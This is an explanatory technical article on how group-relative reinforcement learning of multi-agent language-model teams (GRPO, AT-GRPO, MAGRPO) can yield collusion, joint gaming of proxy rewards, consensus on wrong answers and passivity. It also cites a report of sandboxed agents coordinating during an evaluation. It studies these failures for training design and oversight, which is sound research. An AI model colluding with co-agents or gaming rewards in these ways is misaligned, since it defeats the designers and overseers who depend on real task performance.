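# Collusion and degenerate equilibria among language-model agents trained together with group-relative rewards

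## What group-relative training is, and what counts as collusion

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task in steps, writing text or code, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading the results. Developers often put several agents on one task, for example one that writes a program and one that tests it. Some now train such agents together by reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Many of these procedures are group-relative, meaning they judge an attempt by comparing its score with those of other attempts.

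Agents that learn together in this way can settle into joint behaviour that scores well without doing the task. They may approve each other's bad work, converge on the same wrong answer, or stop contributing. People often call all of this collusion, but economists reserve the word for cooperation that holds because the partners would punish anyone who stopped cooperating. There is little direct evidence that group-relative training teaches language models to collude in this strict sense, and most of it comes from small models. There is broader evidence of failures that are collusion only in the loose sense. The remedies also differ, so people who design or review training runs need to tell these behaviours apart.

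### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The best-known group-relative method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It trains a policy, which is the model's rule for giving each possible next action a probability. For one prompt, the training system samples a group of rollouts, a rollout being one run of the task from the prompt to the final reward. The system then subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

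$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its group-relative advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the actions in that rollout.

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times. One program passes the tests and earns 1, and the other seven earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the push towards the success equals the combined push away from the seven failures.

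The update then raises the probability of actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Most versions limit the size of the step. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains teams of language-model agents, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, but clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than a fifth brings no further gain in that update.

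Implementations differ in the divisor. Zhao and colleagues write it as a general normalising function, and *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. Without it, the advantages in the example would be smaller, at +0.875 and −0.125, but in the same proportion.

These advantages depend on how the rewards within a group compare, not on absolute quality. If the best of the eight programs had earned 0.1 and the others 0, dividing by the standard deviation would still have given it an advantage of +2.65. If all eight had earned the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

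### Partners that learn at the same time

With one agent and a fixed test program, the baseline changes only when the agent improves or gets worse. Co-players, other agents in the same episode that are training at the same time, also change the baseline. A coder's reward may depend on the tests its partner writes, and the partner's behavior shifts with every update. The same code can therefore earn an above-average reward early in training and a below-average one later.

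When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others update their policies, which researchers call non-stationarity. Liu and colleagues point out that if each agent learns independently under these conditions, there is no general guarantee that training converges. The designer also has to decide whose rewards belong in one comparison group, because prompts can differ between roles and between turns. In the coder and tester workflow of Zhao and colleagues, for example, the prompt for a second turn contains the agent's role instructions along with the code and tests from the first turn.

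Often the co-players in an episode are copies of one model, an arrangement called self-play. The copies usually share weights, and each gets a different role prompt. Zhao and colleagues compare sharing one policy across roles with training a separate policy for each role, and find that the better choice depends on the task. With shared weights, the system pools the data from all roles into one joint update, so what the model learns as a coder can also change how it behaves as a tester. A habit that earns more reward only when both roles have it can then appear in both at once.

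An invented game illustrates outcomes such training can reach. Two agents each choose whether to contribute to a task, and contributing subtracts 0.3 from an agent's reward. If both contribute, the task succeeds and each receives 1, for a net reward of 0.7. If only one contributes, the task fails and that agent's net reward is −0.3. An agent that abstains always receives 0.

An agent's best action depends on how often its partner contributes. If the partner contributes in half the rollouts, contributing earns 0.2 on average, which is more than abstaining earns, so training reinforces it. The average falls to −0.1 when the partner contributes in only a fifth of the rollouts, and training then discourages contributing. Two agents that both start at one fifth will tend to contribute less and less, since each drop in one agent's contributions lowers the other's average reward for contributing.

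The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes at which neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. If both always contribute, an agent that stops loses 0.7, and if neither contributes, an agent that starts loses 0.3. The second outcome is worse for both agents and useless to the designer, but it is also stable. Once the agents reach it, every rollout earns 0, so every advantage is zero. This is a degenerate equilibrium, a stable joint behaviour that fails the task but that training no longer moves away from.

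Training can also stall at policies that are not a Nash equilibrium, because GRPO compares only the actions that the model samples. If a better action turns up once in ten thousand rollouts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight will contain it, and the other groups provide no information about it. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the agents have found a good solution, or even that each has found its best reply to the others.

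Agents that adapt to each other can also come to depend on each other's particular behavior. *Remembering The Markov Property In Cooperative MARL*, a position paper on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, describes a case study in which agents learned simple conventions that let them ignore what they observed. The conventions failed when the agents were paired with partners that did not adapt. The same models learned policies grounded in their observations when the task required it, so much of the problem lay in the design of the task.

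### Four behaviours that go by one name

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation. The right term for joint action in a training run depends on who gains, who loses and what sustains the behaviour.

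Enforced cooperation against a third party is the case economists have studied longest. For example, two pricing programs keep prices high, so customers pay more. Each program would earn more for a while by undercutting the other, but neither does because the other would retaliate. The programs can do this without an agreement or messages, in which case it is called tacit collusion.

Agents can jointly exploit a proxy reward without any threat. A proxy reward is the score the system computes in training, as opposed to what the designer wants, and agents exploit it together when their combined behaviour raises the score without doing the job. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to write a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. The reward combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. Two agents could raise all of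 these by using the same words and adding connectives, even if the summaries were poor. The trained pair reached a normalised return of 94.5%, against 36.7% for a single model. Because the same metrics produced the reward and the result, these figures do not show how much the summaries improved. They are not evidence of exploitation either, and Liu and colleagues describe the metrics as simple approximations.

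Agents can learn to agree on wrong answers when they are rewarded for consensus. An agreement reward is given to an agent for matching the answers of the other samples or agents, whether or not those answers are correct. If most of a group gives the same wrong answer, the minority with the correct answer gets a reward below the group mean, and training discourages that answer.

In mutual passivity, the agents contribute little or nothing. The contribution game above ends this way when both agents start with a low probability of contributing. Nobody has to gain from the outcome, which sets it apart from what most people mean by collusion.

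### Two definitions and what they cover

The workshop paper *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of collusion for learning agents in games where each player sees only part of what is going on. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) restates it as a comparison between two joint policies, a baseline and a new one. The new policy is weakly collusive, whatever the agents intend, if at least two colluders each have a higher expected return than under the baseline and every member of a separate, non-empty set of victims has a lower one. Strong collusion also requires both joint policies to be Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz do not check this condition because, they argue, language-model agents need not play equilibria.

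Their own experiment met both conditions of weak collusion. Four language-model agents played Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and two of them had a private message channel. With the channel active, the pair's rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 0.976 to 0.307. The partners' scores rose, in one comparison from 10.33 to 31.80 per game, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. The agents received no training, however, so the experiment provides no evidence about what agents learn from GRPO.

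The economists' approach asks why the colluders stay in line. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, build on a classical construction, the simple penal code. The players follow an agreed path. If one of them departs from it alone, all switch to a path that punishes that player. The arrangement holds if, for every player and at every point, including during a punishment,

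$$\text{gain from deviating} \le \text{loss from punishment}.$$

Two sellers might each earn 10 a round at a high price and 6 under ordinary competition. A seller that undercuts its partner earns 16 for one round, a gain of 6, but both then compete forever, so it loses 4 in every later round. The total loss is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, where the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. The loss equals the gain at δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.8 the loss is 16 and the sellers keep the high price, but at δ = 0.5 it is only 4 and a seller does better by cheating.

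Sivachandran and Paleja call a strategy collusive when it contains a real punishment of this kind and leaves a third party worse off than it would be in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) likewise treats monitoring for cheating and credible punishment as conditions of stable collusion. The evidence behind the formal definition comes from Q-learning, an older method in which an agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. In pricing-game experiments by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning agents cooperated on high prices and retaliated after a deviation. Sivachandran and Paleja base on these results a modelling assumption, which they do not prove, that learned collusion amounts to a penal code. Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* adds theoretical support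 for the broader possibility of learned collusion by deriving a case in which learned policies converge with positive probability to a collusive equilibrium. Neither the experiments nor Possnig's derivation is evidence about language models trained with GRPO.

Applied to the four behaviours, the two definitions give different answers.

| Behaviour | Weak collusion, after Foxabbott and colleagues | Collusion by punishment, after Sivachandran and Paleja |
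|---|---|---|
| Enforced cooperation against a third party | Yes, if the third party is a player in the game | Yes |
| Joint exploitation of a proxy reward | Only if the designer counts as a player and loses | Only if agents retaliate against a partner that stops |
| Agreement on wrong answers | Only if the designer counts as a player and errors rise above the baseline | Not unless agents retaliate against dissent |
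| Mutual passivity | Usually no, because the agents gain nothing | No, where each agent's best reply is to abstain anyway |

The weak definition can miss harm to the designer of a training run, because its victims must be players with returns of their own. The designer is usually not a player in the episode, just as customers are not players in a simple pricing game. To count the designer as a victim, a reviewer has to add the designer to the game and specify the designer's return. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring collusion as the shortfall from the best result the whole system could have reached on its joint objective. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) assumes no rewards in its formal game and sorts each action into a "self-interested" collusive kind or a "socially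 beneficial" one. That is convenient for monitoring agents already in use, whose utilities nobody has written down, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding which kind each action is.

Whether a run counts as collusion also depends on the baseline. Training is meant to raise the agents' rewards, so if the baseline is the untrained model, nearly every successful run will meet the condition that the colluders gain, and the test will depend on whether anyone else lost. Agents trained separately, or against fixed partners, provide a stricter baseline.

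The punishment definition excludes most of what goes wrong in practice. Punishment in the economists' sense is a change in the partners' later behaviour in response to a deviation, so it requires a later step at which they can respond. Under the agreement reward, an agent that gives a lone correct answer loses reward immediately through the scoring rule, and its partners do nothing different afterwards. Agents that each act once and carry no memory into the next episode cannot collude in this sense, though they can still exploit a proxy reward together or agree on a wrong answer.

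The LessWrong post *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion far more broadly than either of these definitions, as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. An honest misunderstanding between two agents could count as collusion under this definition.

For training runs, it seems most useful to reserve the term "collusion" for joint behaviour that serves the agents' rewards at the expense of the designer or a third party, and to call it strict collusion only when the agents sustain it by punishing deviation. Joint exploitation of a proxy reward is then collusion in the loose sense, and so is agreement on a wrong answer when that agreement is rewarded. Mutual passivity that benefits no agent is only a degenerate equilibrium. A claim of strict collusion needs evidence of how the other agents respond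 when one deviates, because high joint rewards or similar behaviour alone are not enough to show punishment.

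## Choosing whose rewards are compared

The designer of a multi-agent run has to decide whose rewards go into the group's mean. The choice may be a single grouping key in the training code, but it can change which behaviour training reinforces. Training with one of the obvious groupings discourages an agent from work that benefits everyone, including the agent itself.

### Three comparison groups

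Suppose $n$ agents attempt the same task in $G$ rollouts, and let $r_{i,g}$ be the reward of agent $i$ in rollout $g$. Ignoring division by the standard deviation, there are three ways to compute an agent's advantage.

Same-role comparison subtracts the mean reward of the same role across all rollouts, so a coder competes only with the coders in other rollouts:

$$A_{i,g} = r_{i,g} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G} r_{i,h}$$

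Within-rollout comparison subtracts the mean reward of everyone who took part in that one rollout, so the coder competes with its own tester:

$$A_{i,g} = r_{i,g} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{j,g}$$

Pooled comparison subtracts one mean taken over all agents and all rollouts:

$$A_{i,g} = r_{i,g} - \frac{1}{nG}\sum_{h=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{j,h}$$

An invented example with two agents and two rollouts shows how much the results can differ. Both agents do better in rollout 1 than in rollout 2.

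| | Coder, rollout 1 | Coder, rollout 2 | Tester, rollout 1 | Tester, rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Same-role advantage | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Within-rollout advantage | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Pooled advantage | +0.45 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

Learning depends mostly on how an agent's advantage differs between its better and worse attempts. Under same-role and pooled comparison, the tester's advantage is 0.2 higher for its better attempt. Under within-rollout comparison, it is 0.1 lower for the better attempt, because the coder's reward rose by more than the tester's.

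### Why same-role comparison leaves the objective alone

The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, which is the direction in which the model's weights must move to make that action more likely. Suppose the trainer subtracts a number $b$ that does not depend on the action. On average, this subtraction changes the update by an amount proportional to

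$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. The probabilities always add up to one, so no change in the weights can raise them all together. Subtracting $b$ makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average direction as it was.

Subtracting a baseline from a player's return leaves the gradient unbiased if the baseline does not depend on the move the player is about to make. Designers of self-play systems rely on this textbook result. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains a model against a copy of itself in computer-generated games, subtracts the expected return of the player's seat and a weighted estimate of the current position's value, neither of which depends on the upcoming move.

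The group mean in GRPO depends slightly on the action, because it includes the rollout's own reward. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to writing GPU code, shows that with $N$ rollouts in the group, this multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 1/N$ without changing its direction. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise shows that using the full group mean is equivalent to using the mean of the other rollouts, up to a rescaling of the learning rate by $N/(N-1)$.

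The earlier example of eight programs, one of which passes its tests, shows this. The other seven programs earned 0, so the successful one scores 1 above their mean. Each failed program scores 1/7, or about 0.143, below the mean of the other seven. Multiplying both differences by 7/8 gives +0.875 and −0.125, the advantages that GRPO computes without dividing by the standard deviation.

The same argument applies to several agents as long as the rollouts are independent. The coder's output in rollout 1 cannot affect its reward in rollout 3, so the reward from rollout 3 can be part of the baseline for rollout 1. The co-players affect the coder's reward only as part of its environment. On average, each agent is therefore trained to raise its own expected reward given its partners' current behaviour. Same-role comparison does not correct rewards that favour collusion or idleness.

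Pooled comparison comes close to this. The co-players' rewards from the same rollout depend on the agent's action, but each has a weight of only $1/(nG)$ in the mean, which is 1/32 for four agents and eight rollouts. Pooling also gives mostly negative advantages to a role with low rewards and mostly positive ones to a role with high rewards. This constant offset averages out by the argument above, though it adds noise to every finite batch.

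### How comparing co-players changes the game

Under within-rollout comparison the subtracted mean contains the co-players' rewards at full weight. Rearranging the formula gives

$$A_{i,g} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r_{i,g} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} r_{j,g}.$$

When agents in the same rollout are compared with each other, each one gains whenever a co-player loses. The advantages in each rollout add up to zero, so the agents are trained to compete for relative position, whatever game the designer specified.

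The difference is easy to calculate in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Let a player's partner cooperate with probability $p$.

With individual rewards and same-role comparison, cooperating earns $3p$ on average and defecting earns $5p + (1 - p) = 1 + 4p$. Defection leads by $1 + p$. (The rescaling by $(G-1)/G$ shrinks this lead and the others computed for same-role comparison, but does not change their sign.)

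When rewards are compared within a rollout, a player's advantage is its reward minus its partner's, divided by two. Two players who make the same choice both get 0. Otherwise, the defector gets +2.5 and the cooperator gets −2.5. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $-2.5(1 - p)$ for cooperating and $2.5p$ for defecting, so defecting is better by 2.5 whatever the partner does.

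The order reverses if both players receive the sum of their rewards and the trainer compares that sum across rollouts. Mutual cooperation then yields 6, mutual defection 2 and a mixed outcome 5. Cooperating earns $5 + p$ on average and defecting earns $2 + 3p$, so cooperation leads by $3 - 2p$.

| Design | Partner never cooperates | Partner cooperates half the time | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
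| Individual rewards, same-role comparison | Defection by 1 | Defection by 1.5 | Defection by 2 |
| Individual rewards, pooled over 8 rollouts | Defection by 1.19 | Defection by 1.63 | Defection by 2.06 |
| Individual rewards, within-rollout comparison | Defection by 2.5 | Defection by 2.5 | Defection by 2.5 |
| Summed rewards, compared across rollouts | Cooperation by 3 | Cooperation by 2 | Cooperation by 1 |

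These leads are calculated from the payoffs, not measured in training. They give the direction of the average update, but whether language models follow it in practice has to be tested. The calculations do show that the comparison group and the reward are separate decisions. Changing the reward from individual to summed reverses the preferred action, while changing the group from same-role to within-rollout strengthens an existing temptation.

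Within-rollout comparison does no damage in one kind of game, the zero-sum game. The players' rewards add up to zero, so their mean is zero and each player's advantage equals its own reward. For the same reason, the comparison does not reduce noise.

### Passivity, and collusion by some of the players

In the prisoner's dilemma, within-rollout comparison only strengthens a preference that was there already. In a task where the agents produce something they all benefit from, it can create a preference for doing nothing. Suppose that an agent can take an action that gives every one of the $n$ agents a benefit $b$, and that the action costs the agent itself $c$. With individual rewards and same-role comparison, acting is worth $b - c$. Within the rollout, the benefit raises every reward equally and drops out of the comparison. Only the cost remains, and since it also lowers the mean by $c/n$,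 the relative gain from acting is

$$-c\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With four agents, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, acting is worth +1 under same-role comparison and −0.75 under within-rollout comparison. The within-rollout value doesn't depend on the size of the benefit, so it would still be −0.75 if the action gave every agent 200 instead of 2.

The contribution game described earlier had two equilibria, a good one in which both agents contributed and a bad one in which both abstained. Within-rollout comparison removes the good one, because abstaining then beats contributing by 0.15, half the cost of contributing, whatever the partner does. Wherever training starts, both agents end up abstaining, as long as they still try both actions at the start.

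Pooling weakens this effect but does not fully remove it. In the example with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, acting is worth about +0.78 when the trainer pools four agents over eight rollouts. If the benefit is only 1.1, the agent's own profit from acting is 0.1, and the small weight on the co-players' rewards makes the value of acting slightly negative, at about −0.006. Same-role comparison would keep it positive, at about +0.09 after rescaling. A pooled mean over few rollouts can therefore discourage useful work when the agent doing it gains little.

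Within-rollout comparison causes passivity, but it also removes one incentive to collude. If a scheme raises the reward of all $n$ players by $d$, the mean also rises by $d$, and nobody gains relative to the others. Two sellers that both move from the competitive profit of 6 to the high-price profit of 10 get no advantage, and either can still get ahead by undercutting the other. Training also stops reinforcing honest work that benefits everyone, because it has the same pattern of rewards as a cartel of everyone, although a designer worried about such a cartel might still find the comparison attractive.

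Nor does it protect against a smaller coalition. If $k$ of the $n$ players collude and each gains $d$, the mean rises by only $dk/n$, which leaves each colluder a relative gain of

$$d\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

When two of four players collude, each colluder's relative gain is half its increase in reward, $d$, and when three collude it is a quarter. Outsiders' advantages fall even though their rewards have not changed, so training discourages whatever they were doing. If the coalition also takes an amount $e$ from each outsider, each colluder's relative gain becomes $(d + e)(1 - k/n)$. With two colluders among four, $d = 1$ and $e = 1$, this is 1, twice what it would be if the scheme hurt nobody. Within-rollout comparison therefore adds a reward for harming outsiders. These formulas, like the one for passivity, follow from the definition of the comparison group, not from observed behaviour.

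### What dividing by the standard deviation does

According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), experiments have repeatedly found that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training more stable and lets the model learn more from each sample, though the theoretical reason had been unclear. The division also removes information about how large the reward differences were, which can matter a lot when agents train together.

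*Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains one model both to write questions about videos and to answer them. It leaves groups with identical rewards out of the update because they provide no signal. When the rewards are almost identical, dividing by their standard deviation makes the signal as large as it would be for a real success. With seven rewards of 0.99 and one of 1.00, the best rollout gets the same advantage, +2.65, as one success among seven failures. In general, a single reward that differs from the other $G - 1$ equal ones gets an advantage of size $\sqrt{G - 1}$, no matter how small or large the difference is.

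Many training rewards include small extra terms, such as a bonus for short answers or correct formatting. These terms hardly matter while some rollouts succeed at the task and others fail. If the agents settle into a degenerate equilibrium in which every rollout fails, the small terms become the only source of differences in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those differences up to produce a full-sized update. The agents may then keep improving at brevity or formatting without any pressure to leave the equilibrium.

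Even without the division, secondary reward terms can dominate the comparison when successes are rare. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that each see only their immediate neighbours in a network and must find tools owned by distant agents. The researchers trained a small model with GRPO, comparing complete rollouts of the whole team on a reward that combined correctness, collaboration quality and efficiency. Efficiency rose from 36.3 to 56.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while collaboration slipped from 48.0 to 46.8 and task success from 0.8 to 0.5. With so few successes, most groups probably contained none, so their rewards could differ only through the other two terms. The paper does not test this explanation. The result fits a team that learned to fail more efficiently, which is a degenerate outcome but not a sign of collusion.

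Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each task gets. A group with one success in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, and a group with four in eight has 0.5, so the same difference in reward counts about 1.5 times as much in the first group. *Tempo-Zero* omits the division to keep the scale of reward differences.

When two players' rewards are compared within a rollout, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The player with the higher reward therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the gap was 5 points or 0.01 points.

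### Shared weights do not make a shared objective

It is tempting to think that a model playing with itself will learn what is best for both sides. The prisoner's dilemma shows that it need not. Let a single model play both sides and cooperate with probability $p$. Its average reward is

$$V(p) = 3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2.$$

The expected reward rises with the probability of cooperating, $p$. It is 1 when the model never cooperates, 2.25 when $p$ is one half, and 3 when the model always cooperates. Training on individual rewards still pushes $p$ down, because defecting always earns $1 + p$ more on average than cooperating.

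The reason lies in which reward multiplies which action. With individual rewards, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 \nabla \log \pi(a_1) + r_2 \nabla \log \pi(a_2) \,\right].$$

Each player's action is credited only with that player's own reward, as if the partner's behaviour were a fixed part of the environment. The gradient of the two players' total reward is different:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, (r_1 + r_2)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(a_1) + \nabla \log \pi(a_2)\big) \,\right].$$

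The slope of $V(p)$ contains two more terms, which credit player 1's action with player 2's reward and player 2's action with player 1's reward. Sharing weights adds the two players' updates together but does not supply these terms. They are supplied when the tokens of both players receive the total reward, or when everyone receives a single outcome, such as the result of one test of the finished program. With the total reward, cooperating earns $3 - 2p$ more on average than not cooperating, which equals the slope of $V(p)$. The same is true of agents with separate weights, so whether a run optimises a team objective depends on the reward each token receives and not on the number of models.

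In one special case, shared weights produce no learning. Suppose a model plays a two-player zero-sum game given as a table of payoffs. The trainer scores a single output twice, as the row player with reward $r$ and as the column player with reward $-r$, and puts both scores into one group. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that the strategic part of the gradient is then exactly zero. The group's mean is zero, so the two advantages are equal and opposite. Both multiply the gradient of the same text, so they cancel. Only a separate penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, would still move the weights.

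The cancellation comes from scoring the same text in both roles. Nie and colleagues attribute it to merging the two roles in one group, but giving each role its own baseline would not remove it. The column player's rewards are the negatives of the row player's, so their means are too, and the two advantages still add up to zero for every output. Ordinary self-play avoids this because each player writes its own text. In their own training, they replaced the contest with a reward for how close a proposed pair of strategies comes to an equilibrium.

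### Grouping by agent and turn

Most published training methods for teams of language-model agents use some form of same-role comparison. The strictest form is AT-GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Stronger-MAS*. They argue that responses can be compared fairly only if they answer an identical prompt. A team's rollouts no longer share a prompt after the first turn, so if the trainer samples complete rollouts in parallel and requires identical prompts, every later group contains a single response.

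AT-GRPO therefore branches at every step. It samples several candidate responses (four in the experiments) from the current agent and state, scores each one and computes the advantages within that group. It then executes the candidate with the highest reward and moves on to the next agent. Each candidate's reward is a team reward, multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus a local reward for the agent's role. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the program's pass rate on trusted tests. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a correct reference program passes.

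Zhao and colleagues compared AT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on the same teams, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO reduced the score on the CodeContests programming benchmark from 17.60 for the untrained team to 10.30, while AT-GRPO raised it to 18.10. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, ordinary GRPO reached 30 and AT-GRPO at least 96. Zhao and colleagues attribute ordinary GRPO's poor results to mixing different histories in one group.

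That explanation is only partly supported. Ordinary GRPO also lowered a single agent's CodeContests score, from 15.75 to 12.12, and a single agent has no partners' histories to mix. On a path-planning task, the team trained with ordinary GRPO scored 96, as high as with AT-GRPO. The comparison also changes the grouping and the sampling procedure together, so it cannot separate their effects. The mean reward over unlike histories does not depend on the action taken in any one of them, except through that rollout's own reward, so by the earlier argument it should add noise to the update rather than bias it.

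Executing the best candidate gives the other agents a much stronger partner in training than they will have in use. For example, if a coder produces a good program 30% of the time, the best of four candidates is good 76% of the time, so that is how often the tester sees a good program in training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also scores its candidates, 16 for each message, against the same preceding conversation, but it avoids this problem because it picks one uniformly at random to continue the discussion. Each agent therefore trains with partners at their usual level of performance.

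The horizon of the reward matters for collusion in the strict sense, where the prospect of later punishment keeps agents from deviating. An AT-GRPO advantage contains only the reward at the candidate's own turn. If an agent broke with a collusive pattern and its partners punished it two turns later, the punishment would not lower the advantage of the break, so this kind of training has no direct way to teach an agent that deviating reduces its later rewards. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model through self-play in board and card games and credits each turn with all rewards from that turn to the end of the game. A later punishment would then count against the deviation. These conclusions follow from the formulas, and neither paper tested for punishment.

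### One return for the whole team

MAGRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes the opposite choice about rewards. The agents act at the same time, and the system computes one joint reward for their combined responses. For each turn $t$ of rollout $g$ it adds up the joint rewards from that turn to the end, giving a return $R_t^{(g)}$, and subtracts the mean return of the group:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G} R_t^{(h)}$$

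This one number multiplies the log-probability gradient of every agent's response. The method uses neither clipping nor a penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues first circulated the work in 2025, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

All agents receive the same return, so comparing them within one rollout would make every advantage zero. The trainer therefore has to compare returns across rollouts. This design meets the condition for a team objective, and in the prisoner's dilemma it would favour cooperation. However, it credits each agent with its partners' good and bad luck as well as its own work. After the first turn, the group also contains rollouts with different histories, a situation AT-GRPO avoids.

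### A separate baseline for each role

A simpler option, between these two designs, is to keep complete rollouts and give each role its own mean. Yuan and colleagues started from a naive extension of GRPO that pooled the trajectories of all players in a game, but rejected it because sharing a baseline across roles is "statistically inappropriate". In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first is more likely to win, so a pooled mean would give many of that player's ordinary moves a positive advantage just for moving first. Yuan and colleagues instead compute a separate mean for each player position and do not divide by the standard deviation. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) also uses a separate baseline for each role, even though all its roles share one model. *Tempo-Zero* does the same, with groups of four proposed questions and eight attempted answers.

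The most detailed study of the question is by Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*. In their systems a whole team receives one outcome reward, so it may seem odd that the agents' reward statistics can differ at all. They differ because not every agent acts in every rollout. A search agent whose team calls on it mainly when a question is going badly will have a lower average reward than the team. Feng and colleagues show that with one mean $\mu$ and one standard deviation $\sigma$ for all agents, the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient is scaled by approximately

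$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are computed only over the steps at which agent $k$ acts. If the team succeeds in 80% of rollouts but only 40% of the search agent's steps belong to successful ones, the factor is (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.16, or 2.5. When each agent has its own mean and standard deviation, the factor is 1.

Feng and colleagues tested this with teams of two agents on mathematics problems and teams of three on questions that require searching. In one configuration, where three 7-billion-parameter models had separate weights, ordinary GRPO led the team to stop calling its search agent entirely, and average accuracy was 28.0%. Using each agent's own mean and standard deviation gave 43.8%. Using each agent's own mean with the common standard deviation gave 39.1%, while using the common mean with each agent's own standard deviation gave 42.9%.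 In this case, separating the standard deviations therefore helped somewhat more than separating the means.

The dropped search agent is a clear example of degenerate joint behaviour under group-relative training. It was not collusion, because the team's reward fell and no agent gained. The cause is less certain. Feng and colleagues point to spikes in gradient size, which per-agent statistics largely removed. But they separated the effects of mean and standard deviation only in this configuration, where ordinary GRPO had collapsed. In the other seven configurations, per-agent statistics raised average accuracy by about 1 to 4.5 points. They seem to protect against unstable runs with little overhead, and to give a modest improvement otherwise. They cannot change which joint behaviour the reward favours, because every agent on the team receives the same reward.

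### Replacing the mean with a robust centre

The group mean is also sensitive to outliers, which matters when a fallible model assigns the rewards. Suppose the grader correctly gives three of eight answers a reward of 1 and four a reward of 0, but mistakenly gives the last one 10. The mean is 1.625, so the three correct answers get an advantage of −0.625 and training discourages them. Subtracting the median, 0.5, would instead give them an advantage of +0.5.

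*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mean with a more refined estimate of this type. The method divides a batch of returns into blocks, finds a centre for each block with a loss function that discounts extreme values, and takes the median of those centres. It did better than versions of GRPO in the paper's tests on mathematics problems and aerial navigation. However, it still divides by the ordinary standard deviation, which a single outlier inflates. In the example, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the advantage of a correct answer shrinks from +0.5 to +0.16.

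A robust centre such as the median can also introduce a small bias if it includes the rollout's own reward. Including that reward in a mean only rescales the average update, but a median responds to it less regularly. Computing the centre from the other rollouts alone avoids this bias. No choice of centre fixes a badly chosen group, because the median reward of an agent's co-players depends on the agent's action, just as their mean does.

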